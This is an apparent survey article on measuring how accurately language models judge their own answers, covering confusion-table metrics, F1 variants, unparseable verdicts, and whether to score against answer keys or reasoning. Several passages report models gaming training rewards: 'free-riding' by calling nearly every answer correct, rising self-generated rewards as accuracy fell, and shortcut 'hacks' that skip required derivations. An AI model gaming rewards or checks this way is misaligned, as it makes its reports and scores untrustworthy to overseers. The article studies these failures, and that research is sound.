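# Measuring whether a language model's verdicts on its own answers are right

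## The four outcomes and the rates computed from them

In self-verification, a language model first acts as the solver, which answers a question, and then as the verifier, which judges that answer "correct" or "incorrect". These verdicts matter most when nobody has an answer key. The operator can discard the answers that the model rejects, or let the model try again until it accepts one, but either policy helps only if the verdicts are right often enough. Researchers therefore test verdicts on questions whose answers they already know. They sort each verdict into one of four outcomes and compute rates from the counts. The rates are simple to compute, but a "recall" or an "F1" in one paper can be a different quantity from the one in another, even for the same kind of verdict.

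### How researchers obtain and score a verdict

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a model's knowledge relates to its training data, provides a simple recent example. It tests OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus, on multiple-choice questions at sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The model first picks an option. In a second prompt, the researchers show it the question, the options, its proposed answer and any reasoning it wrote, and ask it to reply with A if the answer is correct or B if it is incorrect. They then check the proposed answer against the known right option, and the verdict is right if it matches the result of that check.

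Other teams let the verifier reason before it gives a verdict. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) cast the model as a teacher evaluating a student's answer. The model reasons step by step and ends with "correct" or "incorrect" in a marked box, which a program then reads.

The verdict can also be part of the same output as the answer. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to alternate between solving and verifying. A parser turns the text of each check into a binary verdict, and the model tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" or ends its response if it is "correct". *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to follow every step of its reasoning with a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. The last score is the verdict on the final answer.

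These designs differ in what they count. One response from the model of Ma and colleagues may hold several answers, each with a verdict, and a rate over all the verdicts can differ a good deal from a rate over only the first ones. For a model built on Llama-3.1-8B that checks its answers without solving the problem again, they report that 77.27% of verdicts on correct first answers were right, as were 78.22% of verdicts on wrong first answers. The overall accuracy they report for the same model is 65.67%. If it covered only those verdicts, it would be a weighted mean of the other two figures and would lie between them. It is well below both because it also includes the verdicts on later attempts.

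Marking the answers as right or wrong can also introduce errors. Lu and colleagues use exact matching when a problem has one right answer, and check against the puzzle's rules when it has several, as in Sudoku. Mathematical answers are harder to match because the same quantity can be written in many ways. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits rule-based matching programs. One program rejected half of 15,704 rewritten answers that were certifiably equivalent to the original. Another allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. Each such error puts an answer in the wrong column of the table and makes the verifier look worse or better than it is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) supplement the matching program with a language model that grades answers, so that fewer correct answers are rejected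 because of their form.

The rates are answer-scored when the reference standard is whether the final answer is correct. A correct answer then counts as correct even if its reasoning is invalid, which is the source of the main dispute about these metrics.

### The table and its rates

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. As the verifier, it then accepts 570 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones.

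| | Answer correct (600) | Answer wrong (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "correct" (610) | 570, true positives (TP) | 40, false positives (FP) |
| Verdict "incorrect" (390) | 30, false negatives (FN) | 360, true negatives (TN) |

All the basic rates follow from these four counts.

| Rate | Question | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver accuracy | What share of the answers is correct? | (TP + FN) / all | 60.0% |
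| Accuracy | What share of the verdicts is right? | (TP + TN) / all | 93.0% |
| Correct-answer recall | Of the correct answers, what share does the verifier accept? | TP / (TP + FN) | 95.0% |
| Error recall | Of the wrong answers, what share does it reject? | TN / (TN + FP) | 90.0% |
| False acceptance rate | Of the wrong answers, what share does it accept? | FP / (TN + FP) | 10.0% |
| Correct precision | Of the accepted answers, what share is correct? | TP / (TP + FP) | 93.4% |
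| Balanced accuracy | How good are the verdicts if correct and wrong answers weigh equally? | (correct-answer recall + error recall) / 2 | 92.5% |
| Youden's J | How much more readily does the verifier accept correct answers than wrong ones? | correct-answer recall − false acceptance rate | 0.85 |
| Verifier gain | How much better are the accepted answers than the answers as a whole? | correct precision − solver accuracy | 33.4 points |

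Each recall is computed from one column of the first table, and correct precision is computed from the top row. A researcher who wants to know how the verifier treats wrong answers needs error recall, while a user who sees only accepted answers needs correct precision to know what share of them is correct. Youden's J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. A verifier that accepts everything has a correct-answer recall and a false acceptance rate of 100%, so its J is zero. A verifier that decides by coin toss also has a J of zero.

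Accuracy does not show which kind of mistake a verifier makes. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of checking an answer, solving the problem again and looking for some other confirmation. With a model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving again had the higher overall accuracy, 77.25% against 61.58%, but it caught only 56.67% of wrong first attempts, while the other method caught 68.04%. If the check is meant to stop errors from getting through, the less accurate method may be the better choice.

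Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain to measure the practical benefit of a verifier in rejection sampling, where the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. As the number of attempts allowed grows, the share of final answers that are correct approaches correct precision, so the improvement over the unaided solver approaches the gain. They tested this prediction on 144 pairs of solver and verifier. The predicted and observed improvements matched more closely when they raised the limit from three attempts to ten, as expected, since the prediction is exact only for unlimited attempts.

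Zhou and colleagues use a nearly identical term, "verification gain", for a quantity that can have a different value. They compute the share of accepted answers that are correct for each problem separately, then average over problems. If the verifier rejects every answer to a problem, they use the solver's ordinary success rate instead. Suppose one problem has ten accepted answers, all correct, and another has a single accepted answer, which is wrong. Pooling the answers gives a precision of 10 out of 11, or 90.9%, while averaging by problem gives 50%. Both figures are valid, but a paper has to state which one it reports.

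### Reading the LUMOS figures

Ye and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for their self-verify metric, but their argument relies mostly on accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy is 83.76% on questions about academic texts from its training corpus and 54.77% on news questions about events after its release cutoff. They conclude that the model's ability to judge its own answers collapses beyond its training data.

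The evidence for a collapse is weaker than it appears from the two numbers. The model answered 82.97% of the academic questions correctly, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 82.97%, less than one point below the real verifier's score. To guard against leaks from earlier data, Ye and colleagues removed every news question that any of the three models got right even once in eleven open-ended tries. Without that filter, the score on the same news source is 66.88%. They acknowledge that the filter selects for questions the models fail, and they list as a limitation that they did not account for the balance of correct and wrong answers.

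A different problem is that the smallest model's figures can't come from the single table over all question-answer pairs that the appendix describes. On the academic questions, its precision, recall and F1 are all 14.13%, and its solver accuracy is 75.53%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 755 would therefore be correct, and a recall of 14.13% means that the model accepted about 107 of them. A precision of 14.13% then means that it accepted about 755 answers in total, including almost 650 wrong ones, but only about 245 of the answers are wrong. An average of rates computed question by question could produce these figures. The 32-billion-parameter model's figures for the same questions are also inconsistent with a single table, by a small margin.

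The 7-billion-parameter model's self-verify accuracy on the academic questions is 28.00%. If the verdicts cover the same answers as the solver accuracy, the model accepted at most 37% of its correct answers, and it reached that limit only if every right verdict was an acceptance. In that case it rejected most of its correct answers on the academic questions, the reverse of the indiscriminate overconfidence that Ye and colleagues describe in its verdicts on the news questions.

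### Which class is positive

The meanings of "recall", "precision" and "false positive" depend on which class is chosen as the positive one. In the table above, it is "correct". Lu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues follow this convention, and so does *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), where sensitivity is the fraction of correct answers accepted and the false-positive rate is the fraction of incorrect answers accepted. Someone who thinks of verification as a search for mistakes will more naturally make "contains an error" the positive class. The four counts are then the same, but nearly every term refers to something different.

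| Name | "Correct" is positive | "Contains an error" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Precision | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| F1 (precision and recall) | 94.2% | 91.1% |

Under the first convention, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the model accepts, and under the second it is a correct answer that the model rejects. For most uses these are very different failures. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and J are the same under both conventions.

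Both conventions can appear in one paper. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models check scientific claims against evidence and extends the work to self-verification. One of its tables counts the rejection of a wrong answer as a true positive and the rejection of a correct answer as a false positive. Another table, on scientific claims, labels the rejection of a false claim a true negative and the acceptance of a false claim a false negative. Together, these two labels fit neither convention, because "negative" describes the claim in both, while in the standard terms it describes the verdict. A reader who relied on the "false negative" label when computing rates would put that count in the wrong cell.

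The safest remedy is to include the positive class in the rate's name. Ma and colleagues do this with "Error Recall" and "Correct Precision", which take different classes as positive but make clear which class each one uses. They chose these two rates because both directly affect the final answer in their system, where the response ends if the model fails to catch a wrong answer.

### Two quantities called F1

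F1 combines two rates into one by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. The ordinary definition, which Lu and colleagues follow, uses precision and recall and gives 94.2% for the worked table. Xu and colleagues use the same name for the harmonic mean of correct-answer recall and error recall, which gives 92.4%.

The gap is small there because the verifier is good at both tasks, but it is much larger when the verifier accepts nearly everything. Xu and colleagues publish raw counts that show this. After the first stage of training, their model produced 63 readable verdicts on problems from AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. It accepted all 44 correct answers and 17 of the 19 wrong ones. The ordinary F1 of this verifier is 83.8%. By their definition it is 19.0%, because an error recall of 10.5% lowers the mean.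 They prefer their definition because correct cases often dominate such data, and the ordinary F1, with "correct" as the positive class, never uses the count of wrong answers rejected.

A third variant is macro-F1, the plain average of the two classes' ordinary F1 scores. Liu and colleagues use it for self-verification, with a stricter test of what counts as a valid rejection. Macro-F1 would be 92.7% on the worked table.

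Raw counts also let readers catch errors in the reported rates. The same table in Xu and colleagues lists this model's share of wrong answers as 27.0%, but 19 out of 63 is 30.2%. The 27.0% is the share of verdicts that were mistaken, 17 out of 63, and the rest of the column has the same error. Solver accuracy calculated from that column would be wrong, and for some models far off.

### Verdicts that no parser can read

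Some outputs contain no usable verdict because the model runs out of space before reaching one, leaves a tag unclosed, or writes something other than the two permitted words. Researchers must decide how to handle these cases, which belong in neither row of the table.

Many papers drop missing or invalid verdicts. Lu and colleagues discard outputs without a boxed answer, and *Where the Verifier Fails* computes its rates only over verdicts that the checking program returned and reports "N/A" rather than zero where there were none. Zhou and colleagues count an invalid verdict as half an acceptance and half a rejection, which pulls both recalls towards 50% and J towards zero. A stricter policy is to count a missing verdict as a failure. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which uses a language model to grade another system's answers to questions about company filings, scores a case zero when the grader's output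 can't be parsed and includes it in the count of non-correct results.

When almost every output is readable, the choice has no practical effect. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, only 19 of 413,581 judgments on one benchmark were unparseable. In the AIME24 results of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, only 63 of 240 attempts produced a readable verdict, a valid ratio of 26.3%. The other 177 attempts were excluded. Of the 63 verdicts, 46 were right.

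| Treatment of the 177 missing verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 73.0% |
| Scored one half | 56.0% |
| Counted as mistaken verdicts | 19.2% |
| Counted as rejections | 92.9% |

The last row needs an explanation. Of the model's 240 attempts, 44 (18.3%) were correct, and all 44 have readable verdicts. The 177 attempts without a readable verdict therefore all failed, and a system that keeps only accepted answers would have been right to discard them. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection gives the verifier credit for this, although in most of these cases the model had probably just run out of tokens.

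Dropping the cases has a less visible effect. It removes 177 of the 196 failed attempts, which raises solver accuracy within the table to 69.8%, although the model's real success rate is 18.3%. Only 19 wrong answers remain for estimating error recall. After further training, the valid ratio on the same problems rose to 52.1% and the number of wrong answers in the table rose to 58. Comparing the two stages therefore means comparing verdicts on one set of errors with verdicts on a much larger set. Xu and colleagues advise comparing only models with similar valid ratios.

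## The case for scoring verdicts against the answer key

Most published figures on self-verification come from scoring verdicts against an answer key, even though a correct answer can rest on invalid reasoning. The case for this is that keys are cheap and objective, and that in many applications people use only the answer.

### A standard that is cheap and hard to game

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the practical argument. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For many tasks it is hard to demonstrate how to reach the answer but easy to check it. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known one, or run a software patch against its tests. Once the program has marked an answer right or wrong, it can use that result to score any number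 of verdicts on the answer with almost no extra computation.

Judging the reasoning costs far more than checking answers against the key. Xu and colleagues compared 10,466 of their final model's verdicts on whole answers with the key. They had no human labels for verdicts on single steps, so they paid for labels from GPT-5-mini, a language model. To save money, they limited this to 1,200 solutions of about 250 steps each.

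A key also gives a training signal that the model can't directly manipulate. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) credits such rewards with the strong results of reinforcement learning in mathematics and code. Rewards that the model generates for itself are less stable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a training run that used the majority answer among the model's own attempts as the label. The share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising.

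*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that training without an answer key often recovers most of the improvement that true labels give, although a majority vote picks the model's most common answer to each question, which may be wrong. The review also reports that occasional external checks close most of the gap, so a key may not be necessary for every question. The model's own verdicts are a poor replacement for a key. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a self-verifier flagged only 9–13% of the wrong answers on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

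### When only the answer is used

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and 60 of the correct ones rest on invalid reasoning. One verifier accepts all 600 correct answers and rejects the 400 wrong ones. Another gives the same verdicts, except that it rejects the 60 correct answers with invalid reasoning. Scored against the answer key, the first verifier is perfect and the second has a recall of 90% on correct answers. If the verdicts were scored on the reasoning instead, the second would be perfect and the first would have accepted 60 bad solutions.

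If the operator passes on only the answers, the second verifier is worse because it discards 60 correct answers and stops no additional wrong ones. This applies to rejection sampling, where verifier gain measures the benefit, and to any system that enters a number in a form and deletes the working. The argument is weaker when someone will read the working or reuse it on another problem.

A verifier can read the reasoning and still be scored against the key. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model's verdicts after seeing only the final answer with its verdicts after seeing the full reasoning, and scored both against known answers. The verdicts given after seeing the reasoning were better in mathematics and coding but much worse in instruction following. Scoring against a key can thus show whether the reasoning helps a verifier tell correct answers from wrong ones.

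### How S²R rewards verdicts

In S²R, published in February 2025, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to alternate between solving and verifying until they accept an answer.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates prepared examples. Each example contains up to four attempts at a problem, with a check after each one. The wrong attempts come from the model's own answers, and harder problems get more attempts. A stronger model wrote the checks, and Ma and colleagues discarded every check whose conclusion disagreed with the answer key. The model learns to imitate the checks and the final correct solution, but not the wrong attempts. Between 3,111 and 4,614 examples were enough for this stage.

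Reinforcement learning follows, in one of two versions. The outcome-level version gives the whole response a reward of +1 if its last answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't, with no separate reward for verdicts. The process-level version gives each attempt +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and each verdict +1 if it agrees with the key and −1 if it disagrees. A model that gives a wrong answer and then rejects it therefore loses a point for the answer and gains one for the verdict.

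Ma and colleagues compute Error Recall, Correct Precision and Verification Accuracy over every attempt in a response. Verification Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that agree with the key. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outcome-level and process-level reinforcement learning both raised Verification Accuracy, and the process-level version raised it more. Only the outcome-level version consistently improved Error Recall and Correct Precision.

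Rewarding verdicts directly did not produce better final answers. Averaged over seven mathematical benchmarks, the outcome-level version scored 62.4% and the process-level version 62.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 40.3% and 38.2% with Llama, and 44.1% and 44.2% with Qwen2. Both versions depend on the answer key. A bad verdict in this loop can already keep the model from earning the reward for its final answer, which may be why a separate reward for verdicts adds so little.

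### Solving again or checking another way

Before the reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues compared their two styles of verification. In "problem-solving" verification the model solves the problem again, while in "confirmative" verification it examines the answer in some other way, for instance by working backwards from it. Existing models have a strong tendency to solve the problem again. Even when instructed not to, GPT-4o produced a confirmative check in only 44 of 100 cases. The results below are for MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

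| Model | Verification | All verdicts right | Right when first answer was correct | Right when first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Solving again | 80.10% | 87.28% | 66.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confirmative | 65.67% | 77.27% | 78.22% |
| Qwen2-7B | Solving again | 73.28% | 90.24% | 67.37% |
| Qwen2-7B | Confirmative | 58.31% | 76.16% | 70.05% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving again | 77.25% | 91.21% | 56.67% |
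| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Confirmative | 61.58% | 82.80% | 68.04% |

All three models show the trade-off already described for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Solving the problem again has higher overall accuracy but misses more errors in the first solution. Ma and colleagues suspect that the first solution influences the second, making the model tend to confirm its own mistakes. They chose confirmative verification for training because its verdicts are more balanced.

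On first answers, the two styles seem to differ more in how often the model accepts an answer than in how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones. Llama's balanced accuracy is 77.1% when it solves again and 77.7% with confirmative checks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures are 73.9% and 75.4%. Only Qwen2-7B shows a clear difference, with 78.8% for solving again and 73.1% for confirmative checks.

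### Why repeated attempts lower the overall figure

The first column of percentages covers every verdict in a response, while the other two cover only the first verdict. The first column therefore need not be a weighted average of the other two, and in the confirmative rows it cannot be, because it is lower than both. For Llama, the overall gap between the styles is more than 14 points. On first answers alone the gap could not exceed about 10 points, even if every first answer had been correct, so the rest must come from later attempts.

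The model makes another attempt at a problem only after judging its previous answer "incorrect", whether or not that verdict was right, so later attempts are not a random sample. An easy problem whose first answer is correct and accepted contributes only one verdict, while a hard problem, or one where the model wrongly rejects a correct answer, can contribute several.

A different proportion of correct and wrong answers can't by itself explain the low confirmative figures. The later verdicts must also be less accurate than the first ones. If half of all Llama's verdicts were later ones, only about 54% of those later verdicts would be right.

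An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 first answers, 600 are correct, and the verifier is right about 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. It therefore rejects 120 correct answers. The model repeats each of those answers three more times, and the verifier rejects it each time, adding 360 wrong verdicts. On the 320 problems where the verifier rightly rejected a wrong answer, it accepts the second answer, and 256 of those are correct. In total, 1,056 of 1,680 verdicts are right, or 62.9%, down from 80% on first answers because the verifier repeated its mistakes on 120 problems.

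Ma and colleagues do not report accuracy by attempt, so how much of the fall this caused is uncertain. The explanation would fit their figures, because confirmative verification rejects more correct first answers than solving again does and so has more chances to repeat the mistake.

The loop also changes what Correct Precision and Error Recall mean. If a response stops at the first acceptance, its only accepted answer is the final one, so Correct Precision is the share of completed responses whose final answer is correct. It then depends on the solver as much as on the verifier, which helps explain why rewarding the final answer improves this score so reliably.

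Error Recall can rise without any benefit to the user. Suppose 20 of 100 responses end with a wrong answer that the model accepted. If the model also made and rejected 20 wrong attempts along the way, Error Recall is 50%. If it made and rejected 60, Error Recall is 75%, although the final answers are no better. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting verdicts separately for each attempt, along with the number of answers at each stage.

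### Training one verdict per answer

*Stepwise Think-Critique*, first released in December 2025, avoids the problem because each response has one final answer and one verdict on it. Xu and colleagues used a single small model, DS-Qwen-1.5B. For the fine-tuning stage, GPT-5 wrote critiques of the model's reasoning steps. They kept an example only if GPT-5's score for the final answer agreed with the answer key. This and other filters left 5,056 of the original 10,000 examples.

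During reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues added a critique-consistency reward, which is 1 if the model's last score matches the correctness of its final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward changes only how the model writes critiques, while the rewards for correct answers and the right format apply to the whole response. The critique-consistency reward does not measure whether intermediate critiques are right, but Xu and colleagues expect the model to improve them anyway, because false judgements along the way make a correct last score less likely.

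The comparison covers the fine-tuned model and two versions of it after reinforcement learning, one trained with the critique reward and one without. The percentages below are averages over five benchmarks. The verifier gains come from adding up the published counts for all five.

| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Outputs with a readable verdict | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
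| Fine-tuning only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 53.6% | 1.4 points |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 80.9% | 4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 77.8% | 7.8 points |

The change from 11.4% to 42.6% overstates the effect of the critique reward. Reinforcement learning without the reward also raised rejections of wrong answers, to 21.2%, and the fine-tuned model gave far fewer readable verdicts. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it is fairer to compare the two versions after reinforcement learning. Between them, the reward doubled the share of wrong answers rejected and lowered the share of correct answers accepted by about six points. Youden's J rose from 0.17 to 0.32, so the model became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones and did not merely reject more often.

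The average rejection rate of 42.6% gives each benchmark equal weight. AIME24 has the highest rejection rate but supplies only 58 wrong answers, while OlympiadBench supplies 1,805. When all wrong answers are pooled, the model rejected 34.8% of them, compared with 19.5% without the reward. The improvement is still substantial, but nearly two thirds of the wrong answers pass.

The reward also appears to have improved the model's verdicts on single steps, for which the training had no labels. According to GPT-5-mini's labels, the model caught 57.3% of wrong steps, up from 31.6%, but accepted 85.1% of correct steps, down from 93.9%. This result supports the case for the key because it suggests that labels for final answers can also teach a model something about reasoning. However, the evidence comes from one training run on one model and relies on another model's labels.

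Xu and colleagues say that they take labels from final answers because they have none for steps. They don't discuss, in their limitations section or appendices, what happens when a correct answer has flawed reasoning. In that case, only the verdict "correct" earns reward. In their appendix on reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), they report that the model did not end up giving the same verdict every time. That check would not reveal a habit of accepting correct answers with flawed reasoning. They warn users not to treat a positive verdict as a guarantee, but the reason they give is the low rate of error detection.

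### Verdict training in 2026

More recent work still uses the answer key to reward verdicts, but focuses on balancing correct and wrong answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on verdicts alone. They put equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in every training batch, so a model that always gave the same verdict could earn at most half the reward. They also dropped questions that the model never answered correctly.

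Chen and colleagues tested the result by having the models judge solutions from a different model. Training on verdicts raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.58% to 62.31%, while training it to solve problems barely changed it (45.95%). They conclude that learning to solve does not teach a model to verify. Their 7-billion-parameter model is a partial exception, since training it to solve problems raised its accuracy from 64.46% to 68.84%, close to the 69.50% from training on verdicts.

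Training on verdicts also made the models competitive solvers. The smallest averaged 21.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 20.2% for the version trained to solve. The largest averaged 38.4%, compared with 38.9%, and used about a quarter as much text. Combining the smallest model's verdicts with a majority vote over several answers raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. Verdicts from the untrained model raised accuracy by 0.2 points on MATH500 and lowered it by 3.6 points on another benchmark.

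In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of the same three sizes write the answer and the verdict in one output. A correct answer earns 1.0 with a right verdict and 0.5 with a mistaken one, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 with a right verdict and nothing with a mistaken one. They report better verdicts than *Trust, But Verify* (2025) with 51–71% of the training time. That earlier method trains solving and verification as separate tasks.

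Pan and colleagues found that their models called nearly every answer correct early in training. The researchers call this free-riding, because a model that always says "correct" earns more reward as it solves more problems. The models learned to reject errors only when their answers stopped improving quickly. The reward scale probably contributes to free-riding. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it earns *p* on average, and rejecting it earns 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). Accepting therefore earns more whenever *p* is above one third. With S²R's symmetrical rewards, the threshold is one half.

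Their accuracy figures need to be read with caution, as with any test where right and wrong answers are unbalanced. The smallest model's verdicts on AIME24 were 91.7% right, but it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored 95.4%. On MATH500, the largest model did learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its verdicts were 88.3% right, while accepting every answer would have scored 77.4%.

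The same method extends to tasks where tests replace a written key. *V1* (2026) trains a model to compare two of its own programs, using tests to determine which are correct. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier, built on a 30-billion-parameter model, to judge coding agents' work. A verdict scores +1 if it agrees with the unit tests and −1 if it doesn't. Over 91% of the training data had test results but no written explanation, so a method that needed annotated reasoning could not have used that data. The gain was modest in one set of 5,846 cases, where 67.8% of the agents' work passed the tests, compared with 74.7% of the work the verifier accepted.

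*SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar solve-and-verify loop to questions about images, but doesn't reward agreement with the key. A stronger model ranks whole responses by the correctness of the answer, the coherence of the reasoning and the quality of the checks. The ranking captures more than a key can, but it requires a capable judge and makes the training depend on that judge's preferences.

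An answer key can score a verdict but not the explanation that comes with it. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) treats this as noise in the reward, since a poor critique is fully rewarded if its conclusion happens to be right. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a counting problem whose answer is 48. An untrained verifier rejected the wrong answer 54, then recalculated, got 54 itself and declared the answer correct. The program had recorded the verdict as "incorrect", which was right according to the answer key.

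## The case for scoring verdicts against the reasoning

In the counting problem, the verifier earned credit for a verdict that its own recalculation contradicted. A solver can get lucky in the same way, because checking its answer against a key doesn't distinguish a guess from a derivation. One reason to score verdicts against the reasoning instead is that a verifier that reads a whole solution and replies "correct" is making a claim about the argument, which can fail even when the final answer matches the key.

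*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) makes this case for mathematics. Mathematicians accept a claim because someone has proved it, and they usually reject a result that comes from faulty reasoning, even if the number is right. The paper's benchmark therefore requires proofs that a program can check.

Even people who care only about answers have a reason to check the reasoning, because a lucky guess doesn't justify trusting the next answer. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took correct responses from two reasoning models, cut off the last tenth of the thinking, and had a model finish it again. Some of the new endings led to wrong answers. In those cases, the first 90% of the thinking had not settled the answer, although grading by the final answer alone would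 have rewarded all of it.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, tested whether rewarding correct answers reached through flawed reasoning harms training. In a preliminary trial, they used a language model to find such responses and penalised them as if the answers were wrong. Accuracy on AIME24 rose more slowly at first than with ordinary rewards but ended up higher. They argue that flawed reasoning helps a weak model reach correct answers, but that rewarding it later holds the model back.

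The answer key is still the right standard for predicting whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning.

### Four kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is a false step. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that needs only the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B put the sum at about 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its answer was right because both numbers begin with 3. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model computed 26,047 instead of 25,913, but the mistake didn't affect the result because the next step took the smaller of a large positive number and −69. Two errors can also cancel each other out.

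Other solutions leave out a step. Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem with a seven-step plan that included deriving a formula and simplifying it, but did none of the calculations before giving the correct answer, 245. Whether a gap is a flaw depends on how much the reader is allowed to fill in. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs checkers to treat a missing derivation as at most a gap, since the conclusion may still be true and the inference valid.

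A circular argument assumes what it should prove. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the fallacies in Olympiad solutions, alongside proof by example and invented theorems. It can be hard to catch by checking one step at a time, because if the assumed claim is true, every line may be true and follow from the lines before it.

A model that takes a shortcut skips the derivation that the problem was meant to test, sometimes without stating anything false. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes. The model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, tested odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidate sequences until one matched.

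Two definitions show how much the label depends on which kinds of flaw count. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts to find the earliest wrong step and counted missing justifications as errors if they affect the solution's validity. Ren and colleagues ask whether a shortcut replaced an essential part of the derivation.

| Flaw | Label if the question is "which step is wrong first?" | Label if the question is "did a shortcut replace the derivation?" |
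|---|---|---|
| False step | Error | Clean, if the model attempted the derivation and slipped |
| Missing step | Error, if the gap affects validity | Hack, if the gap is the step that the problem tests |
| Circular argument | Error, if the expert notices the assumption | Hack, if the solution assumes the claim it had to derive |
| Shortcut | No error, if every calculation is right | Hack |

Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on 226 solutions with correct answers. A program that looked for wrong steps flagged 85.3% of the hacked solutions, but also 53.0% of the clean ones. They conclude that hacking and step errors are distinct. The two still overlap somewhat, since the program flagged hacked solutions much more often than clean ones.

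Even a single definition can leave room for judgement. Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. But when the final answer is correct, hardly any error has affected it. Even the mistaken sum of cube roots that Wang and colleagues present as a flaw did not. The annotators therefore had to decide for themselves which errors were minor.

### How common flawed-correct answers are

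*ProcessBench*, released in December 2024, provided the first systematic evidence that the problem grows as questions get harder. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. Experts then checked the solutions step by step.

| Problem set | Solutions with correct answers | Of these, with a wrong step |
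|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The shares were higher on harder sets for every model, and no model stood out as much worse than the rest. Zheng and colleagues balanced the sample across models, so the shares are not any one model's rate. The shares also exclude the roughly 30% of solutions on which the experts could not agree.

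Wang and colleagues tested in February 2025 whether more computation when answering would solve the problem. They had Llama and Qwen models produce up to 256 solutions to each question and used a separate reward model to pick one. Human annotators checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts, both when only the answer had to be correct and when the reasoning also had to be sound, but the gap between the two scores remained. The gap was widest for pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. More attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly, so a high pass@N can overstate how many questions it can solve without guessing.

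Human graders found even higher shares of flawed solutions among those with correct final answers on the hardest competition problems. Seven evaluators working with Mahdavi and colleagues read solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Some of these problems have a definite final answer. For three of the five models, none of the solutions with a correct final answer was fully correct. For the best model, 14.3% were. The counts were probably small, since one solution in seven would give 14.3%.

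*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between models in how often a correct final answer came with a valid proof. The test used 112 recent competition problems, and former Olympiad contestants and finalists in national selection graded the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 gave correct answers about equally often, but when the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

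### Solution hacking in 2026

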